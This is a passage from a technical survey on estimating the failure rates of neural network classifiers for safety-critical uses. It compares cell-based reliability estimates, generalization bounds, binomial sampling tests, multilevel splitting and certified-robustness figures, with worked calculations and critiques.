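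The weights also appear to count the profile twice. Under assumption 2 the data points come from the profile, so common images already supply most of the balls, and weighting each ball by its density favours them again. As k grows, the estimate approaches

$$\frac{\int\lambda(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)^2\,dx}{\int\mathrm{Op}(x)^2\,dx}$$

where λ(x) is the failure rate in the ball around x. Take two conditions of equal volume, one with 90% of the inputs and a failure rate of 1%, the other with 10% and a rate of 20%. The true λ is 2.9%, but the formula gives 1.2%. The plain average over the balls, which Dong and colleagues report only for comparison, would be right here. For the normally trained digit network, that average was worse than the test error of 2.35%, so the weights lowered the result at least fiftyfold. If the data covered the domain evenly, weighting by density would be correct, but then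 assumption 2 would be false.

The confidence bound is not a dependable safeguard either. Its variance formula divides by k − 1 however unequal the weights are. If one ball in a hundred carried nearly all the weight, an estimate from 70,000 balls would effectively rest on about 700. The formula also ignores errors in the density and in the balls' failure rates. Assumption 7 justifies this by taking k to be much smaller than the number of balls available, but k was 70,000 for digits, equal to the number of images, and 25,000 out of 60,000 for photographs.

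### What the unexamined cells could contain

The sum for λ accounts for every possible input when all cells are examined, but with only k balls it becomes an average over a sample. The result then holds for the rest of the domain only if the sample represents it. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen found that digit images typically lie further apart than the radius of 0.3, so a new image will rarely land in a ball already examined.

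Even if a verifier proved all 70,000 balls correct, the worst-case bound would therefore stay close to 1. The proofs would serve as unusually thorough tests at 70,000 points, and any claim about λ would have to be justified by how those points were selected. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the estimate to balls around data adds two sources of error, the choice of balls and the low sampling rate, but their variance formula covers only the second. A condition missing from the data, such as heavy snow, has no balls and contributes nothing to the estimate.

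Dong and colleagues applied the image version of their method to a simulated underwater vehicle and a physical wheeled robot. The underwater vehicle had to recognize six objects, including a pipe and its docking cage, in images with 196,608 input numbers, which the autoencoder compressed to eight. Adversarial training lowered its estimated failure rate. For the wheeled robot, which had to recognize five traffic signs, adversarial training reduced the detector's mean average precision, a measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 1, from 0.99 to 0.80 on test data, and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. They conclude from the estimated failure rates that adversarial training can make a system less reliable if it reduces accuracy too much, which a robustness score alone might not have shown.

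The underwater study also shows how λ would enter a system-level argument. The engineers list possible accidents, such as a collision with an offshore structure, and trace each one back through a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to it. One of the basic failures is a misclassified object, and its tolerable probability is a target for λ. To keep inputs roughly independent, they count one image per object, the frame in which it first becomes visible. This avoids the dependence between consecutive frames, but the detector must also locate objects, react in time and track them, and the article doesn't develop those parts of the argument. The engineers propose to derive the overall target from the record of human divers and remote operators, but they found too little data on it.

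The method was compared with plain random sampling on CORONET, a decision-tree model with 11 inputs that helps hospitals decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. The method's estimate agreed with the result of 100,000 random samples, and it found rare failures more easily when the disturbances were very small. An image has far more than 11 inputs, so this agreement does not show that the method is accurate for camera images.

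### Fewer and larger subdomains

Later work on reliability has kept the weighted sum but uses far fewer parts. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies it to groups of cooperating language models. It divides their tasks into K subdomains according to features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task, and estimates how often each subdomain occurs from a usage log. Instead of a density, it uses the imprecise Dirichlet model, which gives an interval for each probability. If mₖ of M logged tasks belong to subdomain k, the interval is

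$$\frac{m_k}{M+s}\ \le\ p_k\ \le\ \frac{m_k+s}{M+s}$$

where s is a fixed number that determines how cautious the interval is. With s = 2 and 10 snow images in a log of 1,000, snow would have a probability between 1.0% and 1.2%.

This avoids the implausible precision of the density estimate only if there are few subdomains. If 1,000 logged images fell into 1,000 different subdomains, the same formula would put an upper bound of 0.2% on the total probability of all the others, although the next image would almost certainly fall into one of them. For driving, the subdomains would have to be conditions such as rain at night, which are much too large for a verifier to prove the network correct on them, so their failure rates have to come from tests.

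The weights can affect the overall result more than the tests do. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), which cites the Liverpool workshop paper, reports that the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A simple weighted average would be 87% if nine out of ten questions resembled the first set and 59% if nine out of ten resembled the second. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites this evaluation and notes that its question mixes were illustrative, not measured. It argues that automated vehicles likewise need probabilities within the operational design domain, not just a list of possible scenarios.

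*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) treats each use of a vehicle's classifier as one independent observation from a stable profile, instead of dividing the evidence into cells. It combines these observations with the assessor's prior beliefs. Assessors state only the beliefs that their evidence justifies, and the method calculates the greatest doubt about the classifier that is compatible with both the beliefs and the observations. The Liverpool group says that cell-based evidence could supply such prior beliefs for road tests. Proved cells would be a natural source, provided that someone has established their labels and the share of real driving they account for.

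## Theorems that bound expected error from robustness in cells

The Liverpool method needs a probability and a true label for every cell, including the many cells without data. Learning theory can derive a limit on the failure probability λ without either. It uses n labelled images drawn independently from the operational profile and a partition chosen without looking at them. The images may even be the network's own training data. Such limits are called generalization bounds because they concern how well results on the training data carry over to new data.

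### Xu and Mannor's theorem

Huan Xu and Shie Mannor published the basic theorem in 2010 and 2012. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, restate it. Divide all possible labelled examples into K cells. Let B be the largest possible loss, and let ρ be the largest difference in loss between a training example and any other possible example in the same cell. (The literature writes ε(S) for ρ, which is not the radius of a ball.) Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples,

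$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]\ \le\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{loss}(z_i)\ +\ \rho\ +\ B\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

If a classifier's loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, then the left side is λ, the average on the right side is the training error, and B is 1. The value of ρ can only be 0 or 1, and it is 0 if, in every cell that contains a training image, the network is either correct everywhere or wrong everywhere.

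The proof is short. Let nᵢ be the number of training images in cell i, r̂ᵢ the share of them that the network gets wrong, and r̂ the training error. With Opᵢ and λᵢ as before,

$$\lambda-\hat r=\sum_{i}\lambda_i\Big(\mathrm{Op}_i-\frac{n_i}{n}\Big)+\sum_{i}\frac{n_i}{n}\big(\lambda_i-\hat r_i\big)$$

The sum containing Opᵢ accounts for the sample having too many images from some cells and too few from others. Since each λᵢ is at most 1, this sum cannot exceed the total mismatch between the cells' shares of the sample and their probabilities. A classical inequality limits that mismatch to the square root in the theorem, whatever the probabilities are, so there is no need to estimate them. The other sum compares the error rate in a whole cell with the error rate on the training images in it. The loss on any example in a cell is within ρ of the loss on any training image there, so the two averages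 also differ by at most ρ.

The robustness term ρ also guards against memorization. A network that memorized its training images and was wrong on everything else would have zero training error, but ρ would be 1, making the bound useless.

Certificates enter the theorem through ρ. If a verifier proves that the label stays the same throughout a cell, and the true label is constant there too, the loss cannot change within that cell. Proofs for some of the cells also count for something. Kawaguchi and colleagues prove a version in which only n̂ of the n training images have to lie in robust cells. For a classifier with certificates for those cells, it gives

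$$\lambda\ \le\ \hat r+\Big(1-\frac{\hat n}{n}\Big)+\text{sampling term}$$

where the sampling term plays the part of the square root above. This looks like the result that a developer with many certificates would want, since every training image in a proved cell lowers the limit.

The partition must be fixed in advance, but the usual certificates cover balls drawn around the images afterwards. Suppose we ignore this and take n separate certified balls as cells, with one more cell for the rest of the input space. Then K is n + 1, and the square root in the bound is at least 1.18 for any n.

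### How many cells a million images can support

The bound's growth with K worried researchers from the start, because K rises exponentially with the number of inputs, as the number of boxes does in the aircraft proofs. Xu and Mannor left reducing this dependence on K as an open problem. Other researchers claimed an improvement in 2017, but their claim was wrong, and for the worst-case distributions growth with the square root of K is unavoidable.

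Kawaguchi and colleagues got further by letting the bound depend on the sample. If T of the K cells contain at least one training image, their sampling term for a classifier is

$$(\sqrt2+1)\sqrt{\frac{T\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{2T\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}$$

so empty cells count only through a logarithm. The total probability of the empty cells is 1 minus that of the occupied ones, and the sample can limit the latter. The bound then assumes the worst about the network in the empty cells, whereas the Liverpool method lets the classifier vote on their labels.

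The table gives both sampling terms for ImageNet, a standard collection of 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, at δ = 0.01 and with every cell occupied. Networks for ImageNet commonly take 224 by 224 colour pixels, or 150,528 input numbers. The last column shows how many of these inputs would need their range split in two to produce roughly the number of cells in that row.

| Cells | Images per cell | Xu and Mannor | Kawaguchi and colleagues | Inputs cut in half |
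|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,281 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 128 | 0.10 | 1.04 | 13 |
| 100,000 | 13 | 0.33 | 5.39 | 17 |

With a term of 0.25, the bound on the failure probability is at least 25% even for a perfect training record, and a term above 1 makes the bound vacuous. The older term is smaller in every row. The newer one would be smaller only if fewer than about one cell in fifty were occupied. Kawaguchi and colleagues show that real data often occupy few cells, but they compare cell counts and leave out the constants. In one experiment, they used a random projection to reduce each image to three numbers, and 60,000 images occupied fewer than 30 of 100 cells. With 30 occupied cells, the newer term would be 0.18 and the older one 0.05.

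The cells must be enormous even with the most favourable figures. The older term reaches 1 at about 924,000 cells, which is only enough to halve the ranges of 19 of the 150,528 inputs, so each cell spans the full range of all the others. One could instead group images around reference images, but a thousand cells would average one per class, and a verifier would have to prove the network right on every image in each cell.

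Both terms are too large to be useful for a partition into cells that a verifier might handle. If we cut the range of every input into ten steps, which is still much coarser than the usual certificates, there are K = 10^150,528 cells. The newer term is then 1.8 even if all the training images fall into a single cell.

### Worst case and average on ImageNet

Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, found that ρ can make the bound useless even for the best possible classifier. For example, a speed limit sign may be so dirty that the same image could come from a 30 or an 80 sign. Whichever of the two the classifier answers, its loss is 0 in one case and 1 in the other, so ρ is 1. If such images have any positive probability, no finite partition avoids this.

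Their remedy is to replace the worst cell by a weighted sum. If ρᵢ is the largest change of loss in cell i, they prove that

$$\lambda\ \le\ \hat r+\sum_i\frac{n_i}{n}\rho_i+\text{sampling term}$$

where the sum runs over the occupied cells. A bad cell now costs only its share of the training images. They add two bounds that replace the worst case inside each cell by an average. One uses the average change of loss between a training image and a random image from the same cell. The other drops the training error and uses the average error λᵢ directly:

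$$\lambda\ \le\ \sum_i\frac{n_i}{n}\lambda_i+\text{sampling term}$$

Than and colleagues computed all the bounds for 20 networks trained on ImageNet. They chose 10,000 validation images at random as centres and assigned every image to the nearest centre. Nobody can calculate ρᵢ or λᵢ exactly, so they estimated both on the 50,000 validation images. The table shows the results for four of the networks.

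| Network | Test error | Worst cell | Weighted worst cases | Average change | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 V1 | 0.302 | 1.527 | 1.527 | 0.917 | 0.625 |
| ResNet50 V1 | 0.239 | 1.431 | 1.430 | 0.743 | 0.546 |
| ResNet152 V2 | 0.177 | 1.337 | 1.333 | 0.552 | 0.468 |
| Swin Transformer B V2 | 0.159 | 1.345 | 1.342 | 0.551 | 0.444 |

Both worst-case bounds were vacuous for all 20 networks, at 1.33 to 1.53, while both average bounds stayed below 1, at 0.44 to 0.92. The weights hardly helped because cells where the loss changes were common. For a classifier, the weighted sum is the share of training images in such cells. Subtracting the training error from the published values puts this share at 99.6% or more for every network. The true share can only be higher, since a search through a few validation images misses most of each cell.

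A formal certificate would supply this worst-case quantity by proving that ρᵢ is zero instead of estimating it. In cells this large, however, the loss does change, so no such proof exists. The bound stays below 1 because of the average quantities, which come from sampled images. The theorem is also unnecessary if we have 50,000 labelled images that the network has never seen, because counting the errors on them gives an upper limit on the expected error that is less than one percentage point above the measured error rate.

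Smaller cells do not rescue the worst-case bound. Than and colleagues varied the number of cells for networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images. These are the figures for a ResNet18 with a validation error of 5.8%:

| Cells | Training error plus weighted worst cases | Sampling term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 500 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 1.22 |
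| 10,000 | 0.28 | 2.30 | 2.58 |

The worst-case part shrinks as the cells get smaller, but the sampling term grows faster, and the total is never below 1. Part of the drop to 0.28 may also be an artefact, because 10,000 cells leave only about one validation image per cell for detecting a change.

The average bounds have a different weakness, which is that they depend on estimated errors. For the same network and 100 cells, the average error is about 0.01 and the sampling term 0.02, so the "upper bound" is about 3%, roughly half the validation error. Than and colleagues note that the average error tends to be too low in these experiments, probably because some of the images used to estimate it were also used in training. They acknowledge that their bounds are non-vacuous only empirically, since the estimates may differ from the true values. For the sampling term, they use a refined version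 from Kawaguchi and colleagues that multiplies each cell's contribution by the network's average error there, which must also be estimated. This refinement lowered the term for ImageNet to about 0.3.

### Dropping the robustness term

A follow-up, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025), presents a bound that needs no such estimates. Earlier non-vacuous bounds for large networks usually applied to a compressed or randomized version of the network, whereas this one is meant for the unmodified network. The bound is the training error plus a term that depends only on how the training images spread over the cells, and it contains no robustness term.

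The bound was computed for 30 ImageNet networks with up to 645 million parameters, using 200 cells and a claimed confidence of at least 95%. Test errors ranged from 12% to 30%. The bounds were between 40% and 56% with randomly chosen cell centres, and between 30% and 46% with centres obtained by clustering the validation images. The bound weakens on smaller samples and becomes vacuous below roughly 10,000 images.

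However, the theorem cannot be right as stated. It is supposed to hold for any model, including one that depends on the training images. A classifier that stores all 1,281,167 training images with their labels and gives a wrong answer to everything else has zero training error and a true error of practically 100%, yet the bound for random centres would be about 37%. The proof appears to go wrong where it fixes the trained network but still treats the training images as independent draws. Once we know the network, they are no longer independent draws, because training fitted the network to them.

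The published numbers reflect this. With random centres, every network's bound is its training error plus 36.65 percentage points. A vision transformer with a test error of 20.3% therefore gets the lowest bound, 40.1%, while the network with the lowest test error, 11.8%, gets 42.2%. All 30 bounds are above the test errors, but the theorem doesn't explain why. The step would be valid for images not used in training, but counting the network's errors on them gives a much tighter limit.

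### From an error bound to a hazard rate

Before these results, *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) proposed using generalization bounds in safety engineering. Engineers already use failure probabilities for hardware, but for new software they usually rely on a rigorous development process, and ISO 26262 requires no explicit probability for it. Kaindl and Kramer want explicit probabilities for learned components. They consider earlier confidence arguments for automated driving, by Burton and others, too weak without them.

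In their procedure, developers train the classifier, measure its error in controlled experiments and calculate a generalization bound. If the bound is too high, they add data, especially rare cases and cases the classifier nearly got wrong, and train again. Once the bound is low enough, they combine it in the hazard analysis with the chance that the computer itself fails. The resulting probability of a hazard must not exceed the tolerable hazard rate.

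Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge that in 2020 the best bounds for deep networks still differed from the measured errors "by magnitudes". Because the bounds ranked networks in a similar order to the measured errors, they suggest using the bounds to choose between networks for the time being. They also acknowledge that adding hand-picked cases changes the distribution of the data, which conflicts with the assumption behind the bounds, and they call their use of statistics heuristic.

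Than and Phan's bounds are only two to three times the test error in most cases, but a bound of 30% is still 300 times the 10⁻³ per input that Siemens suggested for safety-related uses. More data would lower the bound very slowly. Suppose a network has no training errors and a verifier has proved ρ = 0 in all 1,000 cells. To reduce the sampling term to 10⁻³, we would need about 1.4 billion independent labelled images with Xu and Mannor's formula and 71 billion with Kawaguchi and colleagues' formula.

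Kaindl and Kramer also propose ideas that do not depend on a particular bound. They want classifiers to abstain on inputs outside the range where they have shown competence, and they suggest separate models for separate contexts, such as a Californian highway and an old Italian city. Each context would then need its own independent sample and its own bound.

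## Failure rates estimated by sampling

Generalization bounds are loose because they reuse the images that trained the network. Testing on new images avoids this problem. Suppose developers finish training, then draw n images independently from the operational profile and label them. The network errs on each with probability λ, as in n tosses of a biased coin, so the number of errors gives a statistical bound on λ. This bound does not depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network. Developers also do not need to know where the failing inputs lie, because each random draw is a failing input with probability λ.

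### Counting errors on fresh images

If λ is larger than p, the chance that the network gets all n images right is less than (1 − p)ⁿ. If we choose n so that this chance is at most δ, an error-free test supports the claim λ ≤ p with confidence 1 − δ:

$$(1-p)^n\le\delta\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p = 10⁻⁴ takes 29,956 images with no failures. For small p, this rule comes to about 3/p images. The 10⁻³ that Siemens suggested takes 2,995 images, whereas Xu and Mannor's formula needed about 1.4 billion even with perfect training results and a proof for every cell. The images must be drawn independently, so 30,000 consecutive frames from one drive are much weaker evidence. The rule works for any yes-or-no event, so a developer could count only red lights labelled green, and the limit would then apply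 to that mistake alone.

An error-free test is hard to pass. A network with λ = 0.00005, twice as good as the target, gets through 29,956 images without an error only 22% of the time. Its developers cannot correct the error and repeat the test on the same images, because these are no longer fresh. It is better to decide in advance how many errors to tolerate. If the network makes k errors on n images, the exact upper limit p_U, which statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson limit, solves

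$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i}=\delta$$

If the failure rate were above p_U, the probability of seeing k or fewer errors would be below δ. With k = 0, the equation reduces to the zero-failure rule. The table shows how many images are needed to claim λ ≤ 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence, and how low a network's failure rate must be for it to pass the test 95% of the time.

| Errors allowed | Images needed | λ at which a network passes 95% of the time |
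|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 0.0000017 |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 0.0000075 |
| 10 | about 170,000 | 0.000036 |
| 100 | about 1.18 million | 0.000072 |

Without tolerance for errors, the network has to be nearly 60 times better than the claim it is meant to support.

The same binomial sum can also set a classifier's threshold. In *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers*, Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues (2023) use it to place the boundary between "safe" and "unsafe" so that unsafe inputs are rarely classified as safe. For a test that tolerates errors at about half the target rate p, their simplified formula for the number of images is n ≥ (7.47/p) ln(1/δ), which gives about 224,000 for p = 10⁻⁴ and δ = 0.05.

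The number of images needed to support a claimed failure rate p grows in proportion to 1/p. A claimed rate of 10⁻⁹ takes about three billion independent, labelled images, which is the main objection to relying on sampling alone.

### Random noise around one image

Much of the literature on "probabilistic" or "statistical" verification estimates a different quantity, the failure probability of the ball around a single image x₀:

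$$\pi(x_0)=\Pr\big[\arg\max_j f(x)_j\ne y_0\big],\qquad x\ \text{drawn at random from}\ B_\varepsilon(x_0)$$

Probabilistic robustness at x₀ is 1 − π(x₀). The binomial formulas apply here too. Developers need new labeled images to bound λ, but a computer can generate the sample for π(x₀) by adding noise to one image and keeping its label. If the network correctly labels all 30,000 noisy copies of one stop sign, π for that sign is at most 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence, but this bound does not apply to other signs.

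The idea began with Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), who argued in *Robustness of Neural Networks* that worst-case robustness is too strong a demand for practical networks, since real inputs do not come from an adversary. They required robustness with at least a stated probability under the input distribution, which is closer to λ than what most of the tools below measure. Those tools use uniform noise in a ball because it is easy to generate.

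Failures in such a ball can be so rare that plain sampling never finds one. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted multilevel splitting to this problem. The method, which Dong and colleagues later used for their balls, breaks a rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. The margin below is the score of y₀ minus the highest score of any other class.

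1. Draw 10,000 random images from the ball and compute the margin of each.
2. Set a threshold so that the 10% of images with the smallest margins lie at or below it. If that threshold would be negative, use zero. Record the share of images at or below the threshold.
3. Discard the images above the threshold and copy the remaining ones at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, undoing any step that leaves the ball or lifts the margin above the threshold. The copies now spread out over the part of the ball below the threshold.
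5. Return to step 2 until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the recorded shares.

Eleven rounds with a share of 10% and a last one with 20% give an estimated failure rate of 2 × 10⁻¹². This takes about 110 million runs of the network, whereas plain sampling would need 500 billion runs to expect one failure. If the running product of these shares drops below a preset floor, the method stops and returns zero.

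Webb and colleagues tested multilevel splitting on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already shown that, of 500 properties of this network, 328 hold and 172 do not. Multilevel splitting classified all 500 correctly, typically in about 3 seconds each. Ten billion plain samples took about 3 minutes and missed 8 of the violations. On a network with about two million parameters, the estimates from multilevel splitting agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two.

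An estimate of zero does not prove that there are no failures, although finding one proves that they exist. Webb and colleagues note that failing images may have a probability below the floor, or exactly zero. The method also reaches failures through near-failures, so if a small pocket of failing images is surrounded by images with comfortable margins, few copies may find it, making the estimate too low. Unlike the binomial limit, the estimate has no confidence guarantee at a finite sample size. The evidence for it is that it agrees with plain sampling and with the verifiers.

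### Extrapolating from a thousand copies

*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) uses only 1,000 noisy copies per image and records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong class on each copy. If these values follow a normal distribution, their mean and standard deviation determine how often they exceed a threshold, even if none of the sampled values exceeded it. A wrong label counts as a failure only if its confidence is above the threshold, which was 60% in the tests, because Levy and Katz expect a system to warn its operator when confidence is low.

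That choice can hide many misclassifications. In the worked example, the recorded values have a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059, which gives a robustness score of about 96%. But confidences add up to 1, so a copy with more than 0.5 on a wrong class is misclassified, and by the same normal curve nearly half the copies are above 0.5.

The values rarely follow a normal distribution, and did so for only 1,282 of 10,000 test photographs. For the rest, the tool applies the Box–Cox transformation, which rescales the values by a suitable power, and returns no score if a statistical test still rejects normality. It produced a score for 90% of the photographs in one experiment and 82% in another. Passing the test shows only that 1,000 values look normal, and they contain hardly any information about events much rarer than one in a thousand. Confidence also lies between 0 and 1, so its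 distribution cannot be exactly normal. The test therefore does not guarantee soundness, although Levy and Katz regard it as doing so.

The approximation may be good enough for common failures. In *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025), RoMA's scores stayed within 1% of exact counts on networks small enough for exact counting. But when the target failure rate is 10⁻⁹, an error of one percentage point is ten million times the target.

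*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends the estimate from single balls to a whole class by averaging the scores of 100 images per class. The network tested has about 800,000 parameters and classifies small photographs. The averages ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes, for which the authors deliberately used pictures of one type of airliner. Hoeffding's inequality uses the range of the scores to bound the chance that such an average is far from its true value. The paper reports a chance of at most 0.16% that any class average is off by more than five points. This figure takes the range to be five standard deviations either side of the mean, although scores can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With the full range, the inequality allows a 61% chance that a class average is at least five points too high. About 600 images per class would reduce that to 5%.

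Testing more noisy copies of each image cannot make up for testing too few images. Even if all 100 images had perfect scores, the zero-failure rule could not rule out a failure rate of up to 3% for the class. The average also leaves out the images that the network gets wrong without noise, which made up 6.3% of the test set.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose using these tools to produce a certificate for regulators. An authority would publish an acceptable failure probability and a range of disturbances, and an assessor would test the system by sampling, without access to its weights. Anyone could repeat the test, which is an advantage over a developer's own documentation. Their example is an emergency braking system whose camera must handle glare, a scratched lens and thermal noise. The failure rates for the three, weighted by exposure, must add up to at most 10⁻⁹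 per operating hour.

The example contains no measurements. Levy and Perl say that Hoeffding's inequality gives the required sample size in advance, but a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence would require about 2 × 10¹⁸ images. Showing that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ at the same confidence would take 4.6 billion images if none produced an error. Their target is a rate per hour, while the tools estimate a probability per noisy image. Because the sample contains only correctly classified images, a pedestrian whom the network misses in a clean image would not affect the result.

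### Sampling a whole box

Two other methods avoid the normality assumption. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, draw N inputs from a stated distribution and fit a simple shape, such as an ellipse, around the network's outputs. If d numbers describe the shape and

$$N\ \ge\ \frac2p\Big(\ln\frac1\delta+d\Big)$$

then, with confidence 1 − δ, the output for a new random input falls inside the shape with probability at least 1 − p. If the whole shape lies among the safe outputs, so do at least that share of future outputs. In their example, the network has five inputs and three numbers describe the ellipse. With p = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, 291 samples were enough. The zero-failure rule supports the same safety claim with 110 samples, and the other 181 are the price of also knowing where the outputs lie. With p = 10⁻⁶, the formula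 requires 29 million samples.

ε-ProVe, a tool that Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, introduced, resembles the box-splitting proofs for aircraft systems, but a sample takes the place of the verifier. It draws 3,500 random points from a box. If all of them are safe, it lists the box as safe, and if all are unsafe, it lists it as unsafe. Otherwise it halves the box and tests both halves. The guarantee for up to 10,000 boxes is that, with 99.9% confidence, at most 0.5% of the volume of each "safe" box is unsafe.

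On one ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe took 27 seconds to find 2,462 boxes covering 97.47% of a property's domain. The safe share of that domain, estimated from a million random points, was 99.25%. On another ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe declared the whole domain safe in 0.4 seconds, and a formal verifier confirmed this. On a network with two inputs, exact enumeration took 234 minutes and ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds, and their safe shares differed by less than one percentage point. But allowing up to 0.5% of a box to be unsafe is a lot for a safety function. Reducing that limit to 10⁻⁶ would take about 16 million sampled points per box.

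### What a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ still permits

Even if the failure probability under uniform noise is below 10⁻⁶, a ball can contain a great many failing images, which a proof would rule out. The smallest traffic-sign images have 2,700 input numbers, so a ball around the same image with 99.4% of the radius has only 0.994²⁷⁰⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻⁸, of the volume. The network could be wrong on every image in this smaller ball and still have a failure probability below 10⁻⁶. A trained network is unlikely to behave this way, and testing it on the original image would reveal the failure. But the calculation shows that uniform noise almost never produces an image in the smaller ball, because at least one of the 2,700 values nearly always lands close to its limit.

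Structured changes are a more realistic concern. Darkening all pixels by the same amount moves the image along a line through the ball, and a line has zero volume. The network could therefore fail on every slightly darker version of a sign and still have a failure probability of zero under random noise. A formal certificate would cover the darker versions within ε.

The noise distribution matters as much as the number of samples. If developers know which disturbances occur in use, they can apply one random disturbance to each fresh image and count the errors. The binomial confidence limit then covers the disturbances as well as the images. Multilevel splitting is unnecessary unless the target failure rate is extremely low.

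### Treating each certificate as a trial

We can call a fresh image "certified correct" if it counts towards certified accuracy at radius ε. Each image either is or is not certified correct, so the binomial limit applies to certificates as it does to plain errors.

Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 fresh images are certified correct. The Clopper–Pearson limit then implies, with 95% confidence, that the next image has at least about an 89.5% chance of being certified correct. The network therefore gives the right answer on at least about 89.5% of future images under every perturbation up to ε, provided that a perturbation this small does not change the right answer.

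The claim is about the ball around the next image, which no verifier has examined. That image will almost certainly lie outside all 10,000 balls around the stored images, because they cover almost none of the domain. As in an opinion poll, the conclusion carries over to new images because the sample is random, so the balls do not need to cover the domain. Choosing the images by hand would invalidate the argument, however many of them had certificates.

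Counting correct labels on the same images gives a tighter limit on plain error. If the network labels 9,700 of them correctly, λ is at most 3.3% with 95% confidence, compared with 10.5% from the certified count. Every image certified correct is also correct, so the certified count can never give a tighter limit on λ. Certification also takes far longer, more than 11 days on one machine for 10,000 images at 100 seconds per query.

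The looser limit, 10.5%, still holds if an ageing sensor or an attacker changes every image by at most ε, in any pattern, but the 3.3% limit may not. Fog and nightfall change images by far more than ε, so certificates at the usual radii do not help with them.

The certified share of test images is a lower limit on the share that is robust, and Maleki and Adibi point out that attacks give an upper limit. If an attack changes the label of 52% of the test images, at most 48% can be robust. A wide gap between the two limits is a reason to try a better verifier before concluding that the network isn't robust.

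### What current certified accuracies would support

The table applies this calculation to results from 2026. The two rows with Lipschitz bounds come from *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), whose certificates also have to hold for the rounded arithmetic of the deployed network. The other two come from *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), which uses a form of randomized smoothing. In smoothing, the system typically classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. The size of the majority determines the certified radius, so the certificate itself is usually a high-confidence estimate. All radii are Euclidean (presumably so for the smoothing rows), and the limits assume 10,000 independent test images and 95% confidence.

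| Images | Method | Radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Limit on plain error | Limit on error under any perturbation within the radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Lipschitz | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.1% | 11.4% | 21.6% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Lipschitz | 0.141 | 57.7% | 27.5% | 43.1% | 73.2% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Smoothing | 0.75 | 85.4% | 44.3% | 15.2% | 56.5% |
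| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | Smoothing | 1.5 | 72.3% | 32.7% | 28.4% | 68.1% |

(The accuracies for smoothing are the best reported, and may belong to versions with less noise than the certified ones.)

Rounding alone lowered the certified accuracy of the CIFAR-10 Lipschitz network from 36.0% to at most 27.5%. Tobler and colleagues cite a certified accuracy of 78.1% for the best networks of this kind, which would limit the error under perturbation to 22.6%, but that limit does not allow for rounding. Even the ImageNet radius of 1.5, spread equally over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each colour value by only about one step out of 255.

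Training the network on noisy images makes a great difference to how many images smoothing can certify. In the comparison in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), at radius 0.5, measured as the sum of all changes, an older smoothing method certified 69.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs with such training. Without it, the method certified 10.2%, roughly what guessing among ten classes would achieve.

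Recent gains in certified accuracy are small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) presents a training method that raises the best certified accuracy of ReLU networks on two sets of small photographs by an average of 0.37 percentage points.

None of these collections is a sample of what a car's camera sees. To claim an error rate of at most 10⁻⁴ under perturbation, a developer would need about 30,000 fresh images from the road, all certified correct.

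## The case against deriving a risk figure from certificates

A developer who certifies fresh images can get a tighter limit on λ by counting plain errors on the same images. Some safety engineers go further and doubt that certificates can support any claim about risk. Khlaaf and Ryan state this doubt most plainly in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, which they wrote at the safety consultancy Adelard for the University of York's guidance on autonomous systems. They argue that all methods for proving local robustness share the same limits. Meaningful regions and changes are hard to define, and the neighbourhoods in use are arbitrary. Nobody can list all the points near which the classifier's answer should stay the same, because that would mean predicting every future input. They call local robustness an interesting property but find it "unclear what assurances, if any" a proof of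 it would provide.

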